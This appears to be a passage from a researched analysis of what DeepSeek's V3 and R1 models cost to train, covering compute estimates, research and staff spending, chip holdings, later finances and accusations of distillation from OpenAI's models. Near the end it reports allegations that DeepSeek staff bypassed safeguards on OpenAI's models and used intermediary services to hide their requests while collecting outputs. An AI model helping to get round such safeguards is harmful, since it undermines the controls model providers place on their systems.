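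### A prediction from standard formulas

In November 2025, Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, estimated how long V3's training should have taken by putting the model's dimensions into general formulas for the computation needed to train a language model. The result was 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported. Press called the agreement "remarkably good" and concluded that V3 fits the same formulas as other models.

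The agreement is partly luck. Press assumed that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, but V3's pre-training used passages of about 4,000, so the estimate was too high. Press also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation instead of the usual two, which lowered the estimate. Correcting both gives about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the total implied by Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion FLOP per token. At Press's assumed speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, the run would take about 3.4 million GPU-hours, roughly a quarter more than DeepSeek reported for pre-training. That is still close, given that the formula doesn't account for DeepSeek's software and the chip speed was a round guess.

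### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can check the size of the model, because DeepSeek published it. Epoch AI did so from the configuration file that comes with the weights. There are 58 layers with experts, each layer has 256 experts to choose from, and each expert consists of three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers:

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters

This leaves about 17 billion of the 671 billion parameters for the parts of the model that process every token. Each token also goes through 8 of the 256 experts, which have about 20 billion parameters in total. Adding the two gives the 37 billion active parameters that DeepSeek reported.

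Outsiders can't tell from the weights how much data DeepSeek trained on. If it had used 30 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, every estimate above would roughly double, including Press's, which also depends on the number of tokens. There is no particular reason to think it did, and Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion reasonable and in line with other models of this size, but this doesn't confirm the number. Outsiders also have no direct way to check how many chips DeepSeek used or for how long.

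DeepSeek's two papers agree with each other. Zhao and colleagues measured a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs, at which 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. They also report that one training step took 19.9 seconds. According to the V3 report, each step for most of the run covered 15,360 passages of about 4,000 tokens, which again works out to 272.8 billion tokens a day. The agreement makes a careless error unlikely, but it is weak evidence against deliberate misreporting, because a company that invented one number could easily calculate the others to fit.

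There is thus very little evidence that DeepSeek misreported its final run. The reported hours are consistent with the size of the model, the stated amount of data and the speed of the chips, and the people who called the hours false did not identify an error. People doubted the figure partly because V3 outperformed models trained with more computing, such as Meta's Llama 3 models, but that comparison concerns how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing rather than whether the reported hours are accurate.

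### What R1 added

For eight months, outsiders could only estimate the cost of turning V3-Base into R1. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the reinforcement learning. It got the number of training steps, about 8,000, and the average answer length, about 4,000 tokens, from charts in DeepSeek's first R1 paper. DeepSeek had not said how many questions or answers it used in each step, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each, as in the company's earlier work. Multiplying these figures gave about 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI allowed 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, to cover both writing the answers and learning from them, which brought the total to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That would cost about $1 million if the chips worked as efficiently as in pre-training.

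R1 also went through a second round of reinforcement learning, about which less was known. Epoch AI could have doubled its estimate to cover this round, but the number of questions per step was so uncertain that it kept the estimate at $1 million for all of R1's additional training. It judged that figure about equally likely to be too high or too low.

DeepSeek gave its own figure in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which the journal Nature published on 17 September 2025. It used the same method as for V3, again with an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

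| Stage | How to work it out | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 512 chips × about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | reported directly | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 512 chips × about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate was therefore about 3.4 times too high. It came that close, despite relying on two borrowed inputs, only because two much larger errors nearly cancelled out. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That makes 512 answers per step, whereas Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. At 4,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning comes to about 21 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of Epoch AI's 2 trillion.

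The chips also did far less arithmetic per hour than Epoch AI assumed. Spreading the reduced total over 101,000 GPU-hours gives about 17 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, a twentieth of the rate in pre-training. Epoch AI had thought even a fivefold drop unrealistic. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because R1-Zero's answers became longer late in training, but still low. It was likely low because a model writes its answers one token at a time, and the chips may sit partly idle until the longest answers finish. The reported 147,000 GPU-hours is a lot for the work DeepSeek describes, so this check gives no sign that the company understated the figure.

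Peer review adds some assurance, but not about the GPU hours, because reviewers work from what a company submits and don't normally inspect its computers. The reviewers asked for clearer technical details, and Scientific American quotes Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, as saying that the process helps verify a model's validity and usefulness.

### The $294,000 headlines

Many news reports presented the new $294,000 figure as the whole cost of R1. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* said it took $294,000 and 512 chips. The Reuters report in CTV News didn't mention V3, and quoted the figure alongside a remark by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that training "foundational" models had cost much more than $100 million. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* used the figure to challenge Dario Amodei's forecast that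 building a new model could one day cost $100 billion.

In January, people mistook the cost of V3's final training run for the cost of developing a model. In September, they overlooked V3-Base and treated the cost of R1's last stages as the cost of training it from scratch. Altman's remark was about foundation models such as V3-Base, so the Reuters comparison left out the part of R1 that his remark applied to.

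The Scientific American article mentions the cost of V3, but its subheading gives $300,000 as the price of the model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that this figure excludes V3. It gave estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, which are far above the rental value of the final run and presumably cover much more than that run.

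A consistent figure for R1 adds the GPU-hours for its own training to those for V3-Base, including the extension to longer passages, which R1 needed for its long chains of reasoning:

2,664,000 + 119,000 + 147,000 = 2,930,000 GPU-hours, or $5.86 million at $2 an hour

The $294,000 is about 5% of that sum. The total still leaves out DeepSeek's experiments with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which it ran on its older A100 chips before training R1. DeepSeek mentions those experiments in the supplement but gives no GPU-hours for them.

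## What did the figure leave out in research, staff and hardware?

The $5.86 million for R1 covers only the computing that went directly into the released model. It leaves out the earlier research that DeepSeek's caveat mentioned, as well as salaries, most data preparation and the purchase of the chips. Neither the V3 paper nor the R1 paper gives a figure for any of these. Outsiders have had to rely on other companies' accounts, estimates of DeepSeek's chip holdings and, since August 2026, leaked figures on its finances.

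### Experiments and unreleased models

Besides running ablation experiments, researchers check whether gains on small models hold up at larger sizes, and they sometimes train models that they never release. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek needed a whole team for several months, plus GPU-hours, to develop just one of V3's components, which reduces the memory the model uses while it runs.

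The best evidence on how much such work costs comes from three other companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu estimated how much of each company's research compute went into final runs. For OpenAI, they reused a 2025 Epoch AI estimate of about $5 billion for research compute in 2024 and about $500 million for final runs. The other two companies are the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents state what they spent on research compute.

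The documents don't show how much of that went into final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it model by model. They took each released model's training FLOP, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to GPU-hours and then to dollars. They didn't know the utilisation or the price per GPU-hour, so they ran the calculation 50,000 times with random values, mostly between 15% and 35% for pre-training utilisation and between $1.50 and $3.00 for a GPU-hour. Since a company pays for research some months before it releases the resulting model, they compared each period's spending with the models released in a period starting one quarter later.

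The last column of this table applies each company's share to DeepSeek. The final runs for V3 and R1, including V3's own post-training, cost $5.87 million. If that was 22.6% of the cost of all the research compute behind the two models, as at MiniMax, the total would be $5.87 million ÷ 0.226, or about $26 million.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Research compute for V3 and R1 at that share |
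|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $61 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $48 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $26 million |

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. It depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they could exclude Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them. Applied to V3 and R1, that interval alone would give a total between $25 million and $92 million.

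MiniMax's total may also be wrong. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, nearly the same as Denain and Wu's total for twelve months. MiniMax almost certainly spent something on research compute in the last quarter of 2024, so its true share may be below 22.6%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its documents report the fees it paid to outside computing providers but leave out research on its own hardware.

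Chip utilisation during reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Denain and Wu put it at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran at roughly 2% on the same basis, so the appendix's range looks more realistic. Lower utilisation makes a final run more expensive and so raises its share of the total.

All these shares are of spending. Experiments make up a smaller share of the computation, because the chips that run them often sit idle between jobs, after crashes or while someone looks for a bug, whereas engineers try hard to keep chips busy in a final training run.

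The $26 million to $61 million for DeepSeek is only an illustration, because the shares cover every model a company released over about a year, while the $5.87 million covers two models. DeepSeek had also released V2 in May 2024, along with other models, and some of its research served several of them. An estimate of its total research compute would have to start from all its final runs.

DeepSeek may also have needed fewer experiments than OpenAI. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their computing into final runs, because they can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leading models. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, aren't enough to show whether the expectation is right or where DeepSeek would fall.

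Still, the range isn't outlandish. At $2 an hour, that much money would buy 13 to 31 million GPU-hours, enough to run 1,500 to 3,500 chips for a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months and presumably kept using them for the other ten months of the year.

### The chips DeepSeek had

On 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's fall, Patel and colleagues published the estimates that most later accounts of DeepSeek's hardware repeat. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Many of the rest were presumably H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell in China and that DeepSeek had on order. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, which were spread over several locations, and used them for trading, serving customers, research and training. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost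 about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

These numbers come from SemiAnalysis's own modelling of the chip market, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. The firm's confidence in them varied. It was "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, a minimum that is less than a third of the $1.6 billion estimate. The firm did not say what period the $944 million covers. A single year is unlikely, because the cost would then be $2.16 per chip per hour, more than the full rental price DeepSeek assumed.

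Like Alexandr Wang, Amodei misstated this estimate as 50,000 H100s. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he wrote in the same week, has a footnote correcting the statement, which he had made in earlier interviews. He had read about "Hopper" chips and assumed this meant the H100, by far the best-known of them.

The correction matters a good deal for training, though Amodei thought it changed little. An H20's peak speed is 148 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, about 15% of an H100's. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H100s and H800s and the other 30,000 chips were all H20s, together they could do as much arithmetic as about 24,500 H100s, about half the 50,000 that the garbled version implies.

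Even the corrected estimate is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's shares. Ten thousand H800s provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. The final runs for V3 and R1 together used about 2.9 million, or 3.4%, far below the 9.6% at OpenAI. DeepSeek may have done an unusual amount of research for each final run, the chips may have been used mostly for trading and serving customers, or there may have been fewer of them than SemiAnalysis believed. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

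DeepSeek has confirmed that it owns A100s, which it used for early experiments on R1. It first acknowledged owning them in the supplement to the Nature paper, according to the Reuters report in CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. This fits SemiAnalysis's account of High-Flyer's purchase in 2021, but it doesn't confirm the number of chips or indicate how many H100s the company had.

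Amodei valued the 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different from US AI labs". He runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, which are easier to argue for if DeepSeek succeeded with many chips rather than few. His claim was reasonable at the time as a comparison of chip counts, since he guessed that the leading American companies had only two or three times as many.

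The comparison looks weak as a measure of spending. Chips worth $1 billion that last four years cost $250 million a year, a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. DeepSeek reportedly spent 1.2 billion yuan (about $170 million) on all AI infrastructure that year. The DeepSeek figure leaves out the continuing use of chips bought earlier, but including it would hardly close the gap. Amodei did expect the difference in chips to grow as the export controls took effect.

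### Renting or owning 2,048 chips

Some critics wanted to replace the $5.6 million with the price of the hardware. That could make V3 much more expensive, depending on how much of that price one assigns to V3.

No reliable H800 price is public, so this calculation uses an average. Patel and colleagues' figure of $1.6 billion for 50,000 GPUs comes to $32,000 each, including a share of the server. At that price, 2,048 GPUs cost $65.5 million. If they last four years, they provide about 71.8 million GPU-hours, of which V3 used 2.788 million. SemiAnalysis's $944 million figure for operating costs adds another 59% to the hardware cost if it covers the same four years.

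| | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the cluster | 2,048 × $32,000 | $65.5 million |
| V3's share of the purchase price | 2.788 million GPU-hours × $0.91 | $2.55 million |
| V3's share of the operating costs | 2.788 million GPU-hours × $0.54 | $1.50 million |
| Cost of the run to an owner | sum of the two shares | $4.05 million |
| Cost of the run to a tenant | 2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 | $5.58 million |

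Renting and owning the chips for the run would thus cost fairly similar amounts. The $32,000 average may be too low for an H800 because it includes cheaper H20s, but at $45,000 a chip the owner's cost would still be only $5.1 million. Amodei's valuation implies a lower price, about $20,000 a chip, though that may leave out the rest of the server.

The owner's cost also assumes that the chips are always in use. An owner pays for idle hours, while a renter may not have to. On the figures in the table, owning is cheaper than renting only if the cluster is busy at least 73% of the time. A company that buys 2,048 GPUs for one two-month run and then leaves them idle has spent the full $65.5 million on that run, plus electricity.

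Ownership matters far more to a newcomer, who would need $65.5 million before training anything, about 12 times the rental value of the run. A newcomer could avoid this by renting. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research compute and that Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers. But the newcomer would still have to find a provider with 2,048 suitable chips, linked together in one place and free for two months.

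The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, so by late 2024 a Chinese competitor could no longer legally buy a new cluster like DeepSeek's. Amodei thought DeepSeek's H800s had probably shipped before the ban. A rent of $2 an hour doesn't reflect the advantage of already having them.

Training V3 used about 4% of the fleet's chips for about 4% of their four-year working life, so taking the $1.6 billion as the model's true cost would be the opposite mistake.

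### Staff and data

Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in January 2025. They also repeated a claim that the company offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million a year. Such offers were surely exceptional, but if all 150 employees had earned $1.3 million, the annual wage bill would have been $195 million.

MiniMax and Z.ai again give a rough idea of what is normal. Epoch AI's breakdown, which includes payment in shares, covers the first nine months of 2025 for MiniMax and the first six for Z.ai:

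| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing to serve customers | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total expenses | $314 million | $312 million |

Staff made up 15% of MiniMax's expenses and 23% of Z.ai's. The two companies spent 34 and 39 cents on staff for every dollar of research compute. Applying these ratios to the illustrative $26 million to $61 million adds $9 million to $24 million for staff, or between $60,000 and $160,000 per DeepSeek employee. That looks low for a company that competes for China's best AI researchers, so the real wage bill was probably at or above the top of this range. Salaries alone could easily have cost more than V3's final run.

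The cost of data is harder to isolate because it is spread across the other categories. A developer uses GPU-hours, which count as research compute, to filter text and generate new examples. It also pays people to design the filters, write worked solutions and check the results. DeepSeek has priced one small part of this work, the 5,000 GPU-hours it used to create fine-tuning data for R1. It gave no price for collecting and cleaning V3's 14.8 trillion tokens.

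*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later generation of models, describes some of the work of preparing training data. The researchers filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk or from templates, and they made a particular effort to collect long documents such as scientific papers. A company can save much of this effort if it trains on another model's outputs, and some critics accused DeepSeek of doing so.

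### What DeepSeek's later finances show

DeepSeek is a private company and publishes no accounts. The first detailed figures appeared in August 2026, when two people who knew its finances spoke to an American technology news site for The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. The Chinese technology site 智东西 relayed the main numbers in *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026):

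| | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 million yuan ($7 million) | 475 million yuan ($71 million) |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan ($130 million) | 715 million yuan ($106 million) |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) | 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) |

The infrastructure line covers rented servers as well as chips and other equipment DeepSeek bought. Average monthly spending on it rose nearly sixteenfold from 2025 to 2026. In seven months, DeepSeek reportedly spent about as much on infrastructure as SemiAnalysis had estimated all of DeepSeek's servers were worth in January 2025.

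DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan, far less than the 11 billion it spent on infrastructure, although its revenue was only 475 million. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns that revenue and infrastructure spending are different financial measures, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the loss. A company pays for a chip when it buys it, but its accounts spread the expense over the chip's useful life. Adding DeepSeek's revenue to its net loss gives a rough total for its recorded expenses, about 1.2 billion yuan. Most of the 11 billion must therefore be equipment or advance payments that will reduce later results.

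The same calculation for 2025 gives recorded expenses of about 980 million yuan, or $137 million, unless DeepSeek had substantial income from elsewhere. SemiAnalysis estimated that its servers were worth $1.6 billion. If they last four years, they lose $400 million of value a year, nearly three times DeepSeek's total recorded expenses. The company can't have had all those servers on its own books at that value. High-Flyer may own many of them and let DeepSeek use them cheaply, which would fit the way the two firms share resources, or the estimate may have been too high.

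The sum also rules out all 150 employees earning $1.3 million. But it is less informative about V3, because DeepSeek trained that model in 2024 and the leaked figures start in 2025. The figures also come from unnamed people, at a time when DeepSeek was negotiating with investors and had an interest in how its finances looked.

DeepSeek stopped advertising its training costs. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4*, which describes models released in April 2026, has no cost table like V3's, and none of the report's sections is about cost. It does give the size of the models and the amount of data, so the six-FLOP rule still works:

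V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion active parameters × 32 trillion tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pre-training both models took nearly four times as much arithmetic as pre-training V3. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the company still trained on Nvidia chips. If those chips ran at the same effective speed as V3's H800s, pre-training both models took about 9.9 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $20 million at $2 an hour.

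The V4 models probably cost more than $20 million. DeepSeek's researchers describe serious instability during the runs, and found that returning to an earlier saved version fixed it only temporarily. In post-training, they trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them. The $20 million includes none of that extra work. Even if it doubled the bill, the final runs would come to about 2% of what DeepSeek reportedly spent on infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, although much of that equipment will serve later models and paying customers.

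DeepSeek, previously funded by High-Flyer, also began to raise money from outside investors. 钛媒体's July 2026 article *DeepSeek冲刺IPO，“AI四小强”的估值都要重算了* reports a first round of about $7 billion, including about 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, the largest contribution by any investor. DeepSeek's plans for the money included building data centres, buying AI chips in bulk, designing its own chip for running models, and at least doubling the staff of every department.

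The second round raised $15 billion, nearly double the original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). DeepSeek had revealed no details by 20 November, when Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* identified the investors from official company registration records. 投中网's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026) reports that Liang kept control of about 75% of the shares.

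China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026) mentions a plan to add about one gigawatt of computing capacity, far more than the cluster that trained V3 used. If each chip needs around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, V3's 2,048 GPUs drew about 3 megawatts, so one gigawatt could power more than 300 such clusters. Liang evidently thinks money still matters despite efficient training. Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, quotes him as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

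These sums are for DeepSeek's future plans and can't show what it spent on V3, but a stock market listing might. DeepSeek has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a share sale in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). The shares are expected to start trading in 2027, according to press reports. Listing documents in mainland China normally include accounts for the last three full years. If DeepSeek files on that schedule, its documents should cover 2024, when it trained V3, and they may separate research compute from salaries and equipment, as MiniMax's and Z.ai's did.

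## Did DeepSeek train on the outputs of stronger models?

DeepSeek trained V3's chat version on the outputs of its own internal reasoning model, which it disclosed in the same report as the cost figure. V3-Base also learned from web pages that contained answers by OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse DeepSeek of deliberately collecting their models' answers as training material, but neither has published evidence that it did so in time for V3. Even if it did, using those answers could hardly have reduced the $5.576 million, because almost all of that sum is for pre-training.

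### How distillation saves computing

A student model learns from every token of a finished answer, so it doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts that its teacher made during reinforcement learning.

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with reinforcement learning, using a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek's researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on the roughly 800,000 samples they had prepared for R1. Most of those samples came from DeepSeek's own reasoning models.

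| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled copy did better on every test, and it was very cheap to make. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, and the model went through them two or three times. By the six-FLOP rule:

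6 × 32 billion parameters × 4.3 billion tokens × 2 to 3 passes ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

At the speed V3's chips reached in pre-training, that takes 1,300 to 2,000 GPU-hours, or at most about $4,000 at $2 an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of the teacher model and Alibaba's base model.

The best-known example of such a saving is the much older DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much computing to train.

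That ratio is a poor guide to what V3 would have cost without a teacher. Applying the 3% to V3 gives $186 million, but DistilBERT learned from its teacher throughout its training, whereas V3 learned from one only in post-training, which accounts for 5,000 of its 2,788,000 reported GPU-hours. DistilBERT was also smaller than its teacher, while V3 is the same size as R1. The 97% refers to language-understanding tests from the 2010s, which are much narrower than what people expect of a chatbot.

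Distillation also affected V3's apparent cost, because it improved the finished model without changing the number of GPU-hours used for pre-training. Each GPU-hour therefore seems to have produced more capability.

### DeepSeek's reasoning models as V3's teachers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes distilling reasoning from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models" into V3. DeepSeek had not yet released R1, so the teacher was an internal model. The researchers wanted V3 to check and reconsider its work as R1 did, but in shorter answers, and they reported a notable improvement in V3's reasoning.

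The test scores in *DeepSeek-R1* suggest that the teacher model helped V3 more with mathematics than with factual knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, V3-Base scored 87.1% before any post-training, the chat version 88.5%, and GPT-4o 87.2%. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, V3 scored 24.9% and GPT-4o 38.2%. But on AIME 2024, V3 solved 39.2% of the problems, far more than GPT-4o (9.3%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%). Ordinary post-training also improves mathematics, so the teacher doesn't explain all of that lead. Still, V3's mathematical ability came partly from another model, so judging its efficiency by its mathematics scores attributes too much to its 2.788 million GPU-hours of training.

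DeepSeek's cost table has no line for making this teacher. The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training can't plausibly include it, since training R1-Zero alone took 101,000. They may not even include generating the teacher's examples for V3. DeepSeek's later breakdown of R1's costs listed creating the fine-tuning data separately, also at 5,000 GPU-hours. The cost of making the teacher probably falls under the "prior research" that DeepSeek said it had left out.

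DeepSeek has not published the cost of the internal teacher. If training it took 147,000 GPU-hours, as R1's additional training did, it would have cost 29 times as much as V3's listed post-training but added only about 5% to V3's total. This assumes that DeepSeek built the teacher on V3-Base, whose pre-training is already in the table. If DeepSeek used an older base model, the teacher's full cost would also include that model's pre-training.

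DeepSeek also used V3 to develop R1. It had V3 rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable form, and it reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1. This makes it hard to separate the costs of V3 and R1.

### Chatbot text on the web

*DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and used no synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for training. It adds that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so V3-Base may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. The paper says DeepSeek did not intentionally add such text in the last phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best data.

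V3-Base's data ran to July 2024, 20 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it very likely included some chatbot text. That text may well have improved the model at no cost to DeepSeek, but every other developer who crawled the web in 2024 could get the same benefit. This benefit might help explain why a 2024 model needed less computing than a 2022 model of similar ability, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek would need less than other developers at the time.

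Accidental and deliberate copying can also overlap. People post large collections of ChatGPT's answers online, and a developer may notice them and keep them because they improve the model. DeepSeek does not say in its statement how much of this text it found or whether it tried to remove any. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI companies on openness, gave DeepSeek no credit for explaining how it acquired its data. The assessors found V3-Base's sources clearer than before, but couldn't tell whether material such as the e-books came from crawling or from existing collections. They also found that DeepSeek had not fully explained where it got the data for turning the base model into R1.

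### The accusations of 2025

OpenAI made its accusation public on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". The statement did not name a DeepSeek model or give a date or a quantity of data.

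David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that OpenAI had evidence of distillation (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). He called the evidence "substantial" in a television interview, but DatacenterDynamics noted that OpenAI had not provided any proof.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was also investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's data, according to *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025). If the group did take the data, it did so by late January 2025, so the data could have contributed to V3 or R1. That makes the case more relevant to the cost figure than later accusations, though evidence that someone took data would not show what DeepSeek did with it.

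All three had reasons to favour the accusation. OpenAI was charging 27 times as much for o1's output as DeepSeek charged for R1's, and would have found it awkward if a rival had matched o1 independently for so little money. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, and Sacks spoke for a government that wanted to keep the United States ahead of China.

Some of the confusion came from DeepSeek's own use of the word "distillation". DeepSeek had announced that it distilled R1 into smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The smaller models learned from R1, as an interview in the University of Michigan's *Unpacking DeepSeek* pointed out, so DeepSeek was not admitting that it had trained R1 on another model's outputs.

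In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model, going further than OpenAI had in January. The committee relied on OpenAI for at least part of its evidence. According to CyberScoop, an unnamed OpenAI executive told the committee that DeepSeek's employees had bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's models "to extract reasoning outputs". OpenAI also claimed, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025), that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to "filter and transform training data".

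If the reasoning outputs came from o1, they can't have been in V3-Base's pre-training data, which ended two months before OpenAI announced o1. They could still have helped with post-training.

The claim about filtering could matter more for V3. A developer can ask a strong model to rate a sample of web pages, then train a small model to rate the rest by the same standard. The base model would learn more from each token, and DeepSeek could still truthfully say that it had used no synthetic data. But in the passages that Claims Journal and CyberScoop quote, OpenAI doesn't say which DeepSeek model benefited or when, and outsiders can't estimate how much the filtering improved the data.

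The committee had its own interest in the finding, since the same report called for tighter export controls. CyberScoop found OpenAI's complaint ironic because the company faces lawsuits for allegedly using other people's work to train its models. Those lawsuits don't affect whether OpenAI's account is true.

### DeepSeek's answer to the reviewers

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, in documents that accompanied the Nature version of the R1 paper. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports, but they acknowledged that the base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web.

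DeepSeek had an interest in denying the charge, and it did not publish the training data that would settle the matter. Huan Sun of Ohio State University nevertheless called the reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs. But Tunstall thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without those outputs.

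R1-Zero's results also suggest that R1 did not need copied reasoning for most of its mathematical ability, if DeepSeek's account of the training is accurate. DeepSeek says R1-Zero had no worked examples to learn from, yet it scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, close to the 79.8% scored by R1, which did have them. Successful replications, however, show only that a developer could have done without OpenAI's outputs, not that DeepSeek did.

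DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples for R1, and its statement about V3-Base covers only pre-training. Neither covers the fine-tuning examples that turned V3-Base into a chat assistant, some of which DeepSeek reused to train R1 on writing, factual questions and translation. DeepSeek could have collected such examples from GPT-4o without contradicting either statement. There is no public proof that it did, but deliberate copying at this stage would be the easiest to reconcile with what the company has said.

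### The 2026 disclosures

OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026. NDTV reports that accounts associated with DeepSeek's employees had accessed OpenAI's models through intermediary services that hid the source of the requests, and that the employees had written software to collect outputs from American models. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about the memo.

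This evidence concerns models later than R1. The memo accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's outputs to train its next generation of models, according to Taipei Times (2026). FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says the activity continued in the year after R1's release.

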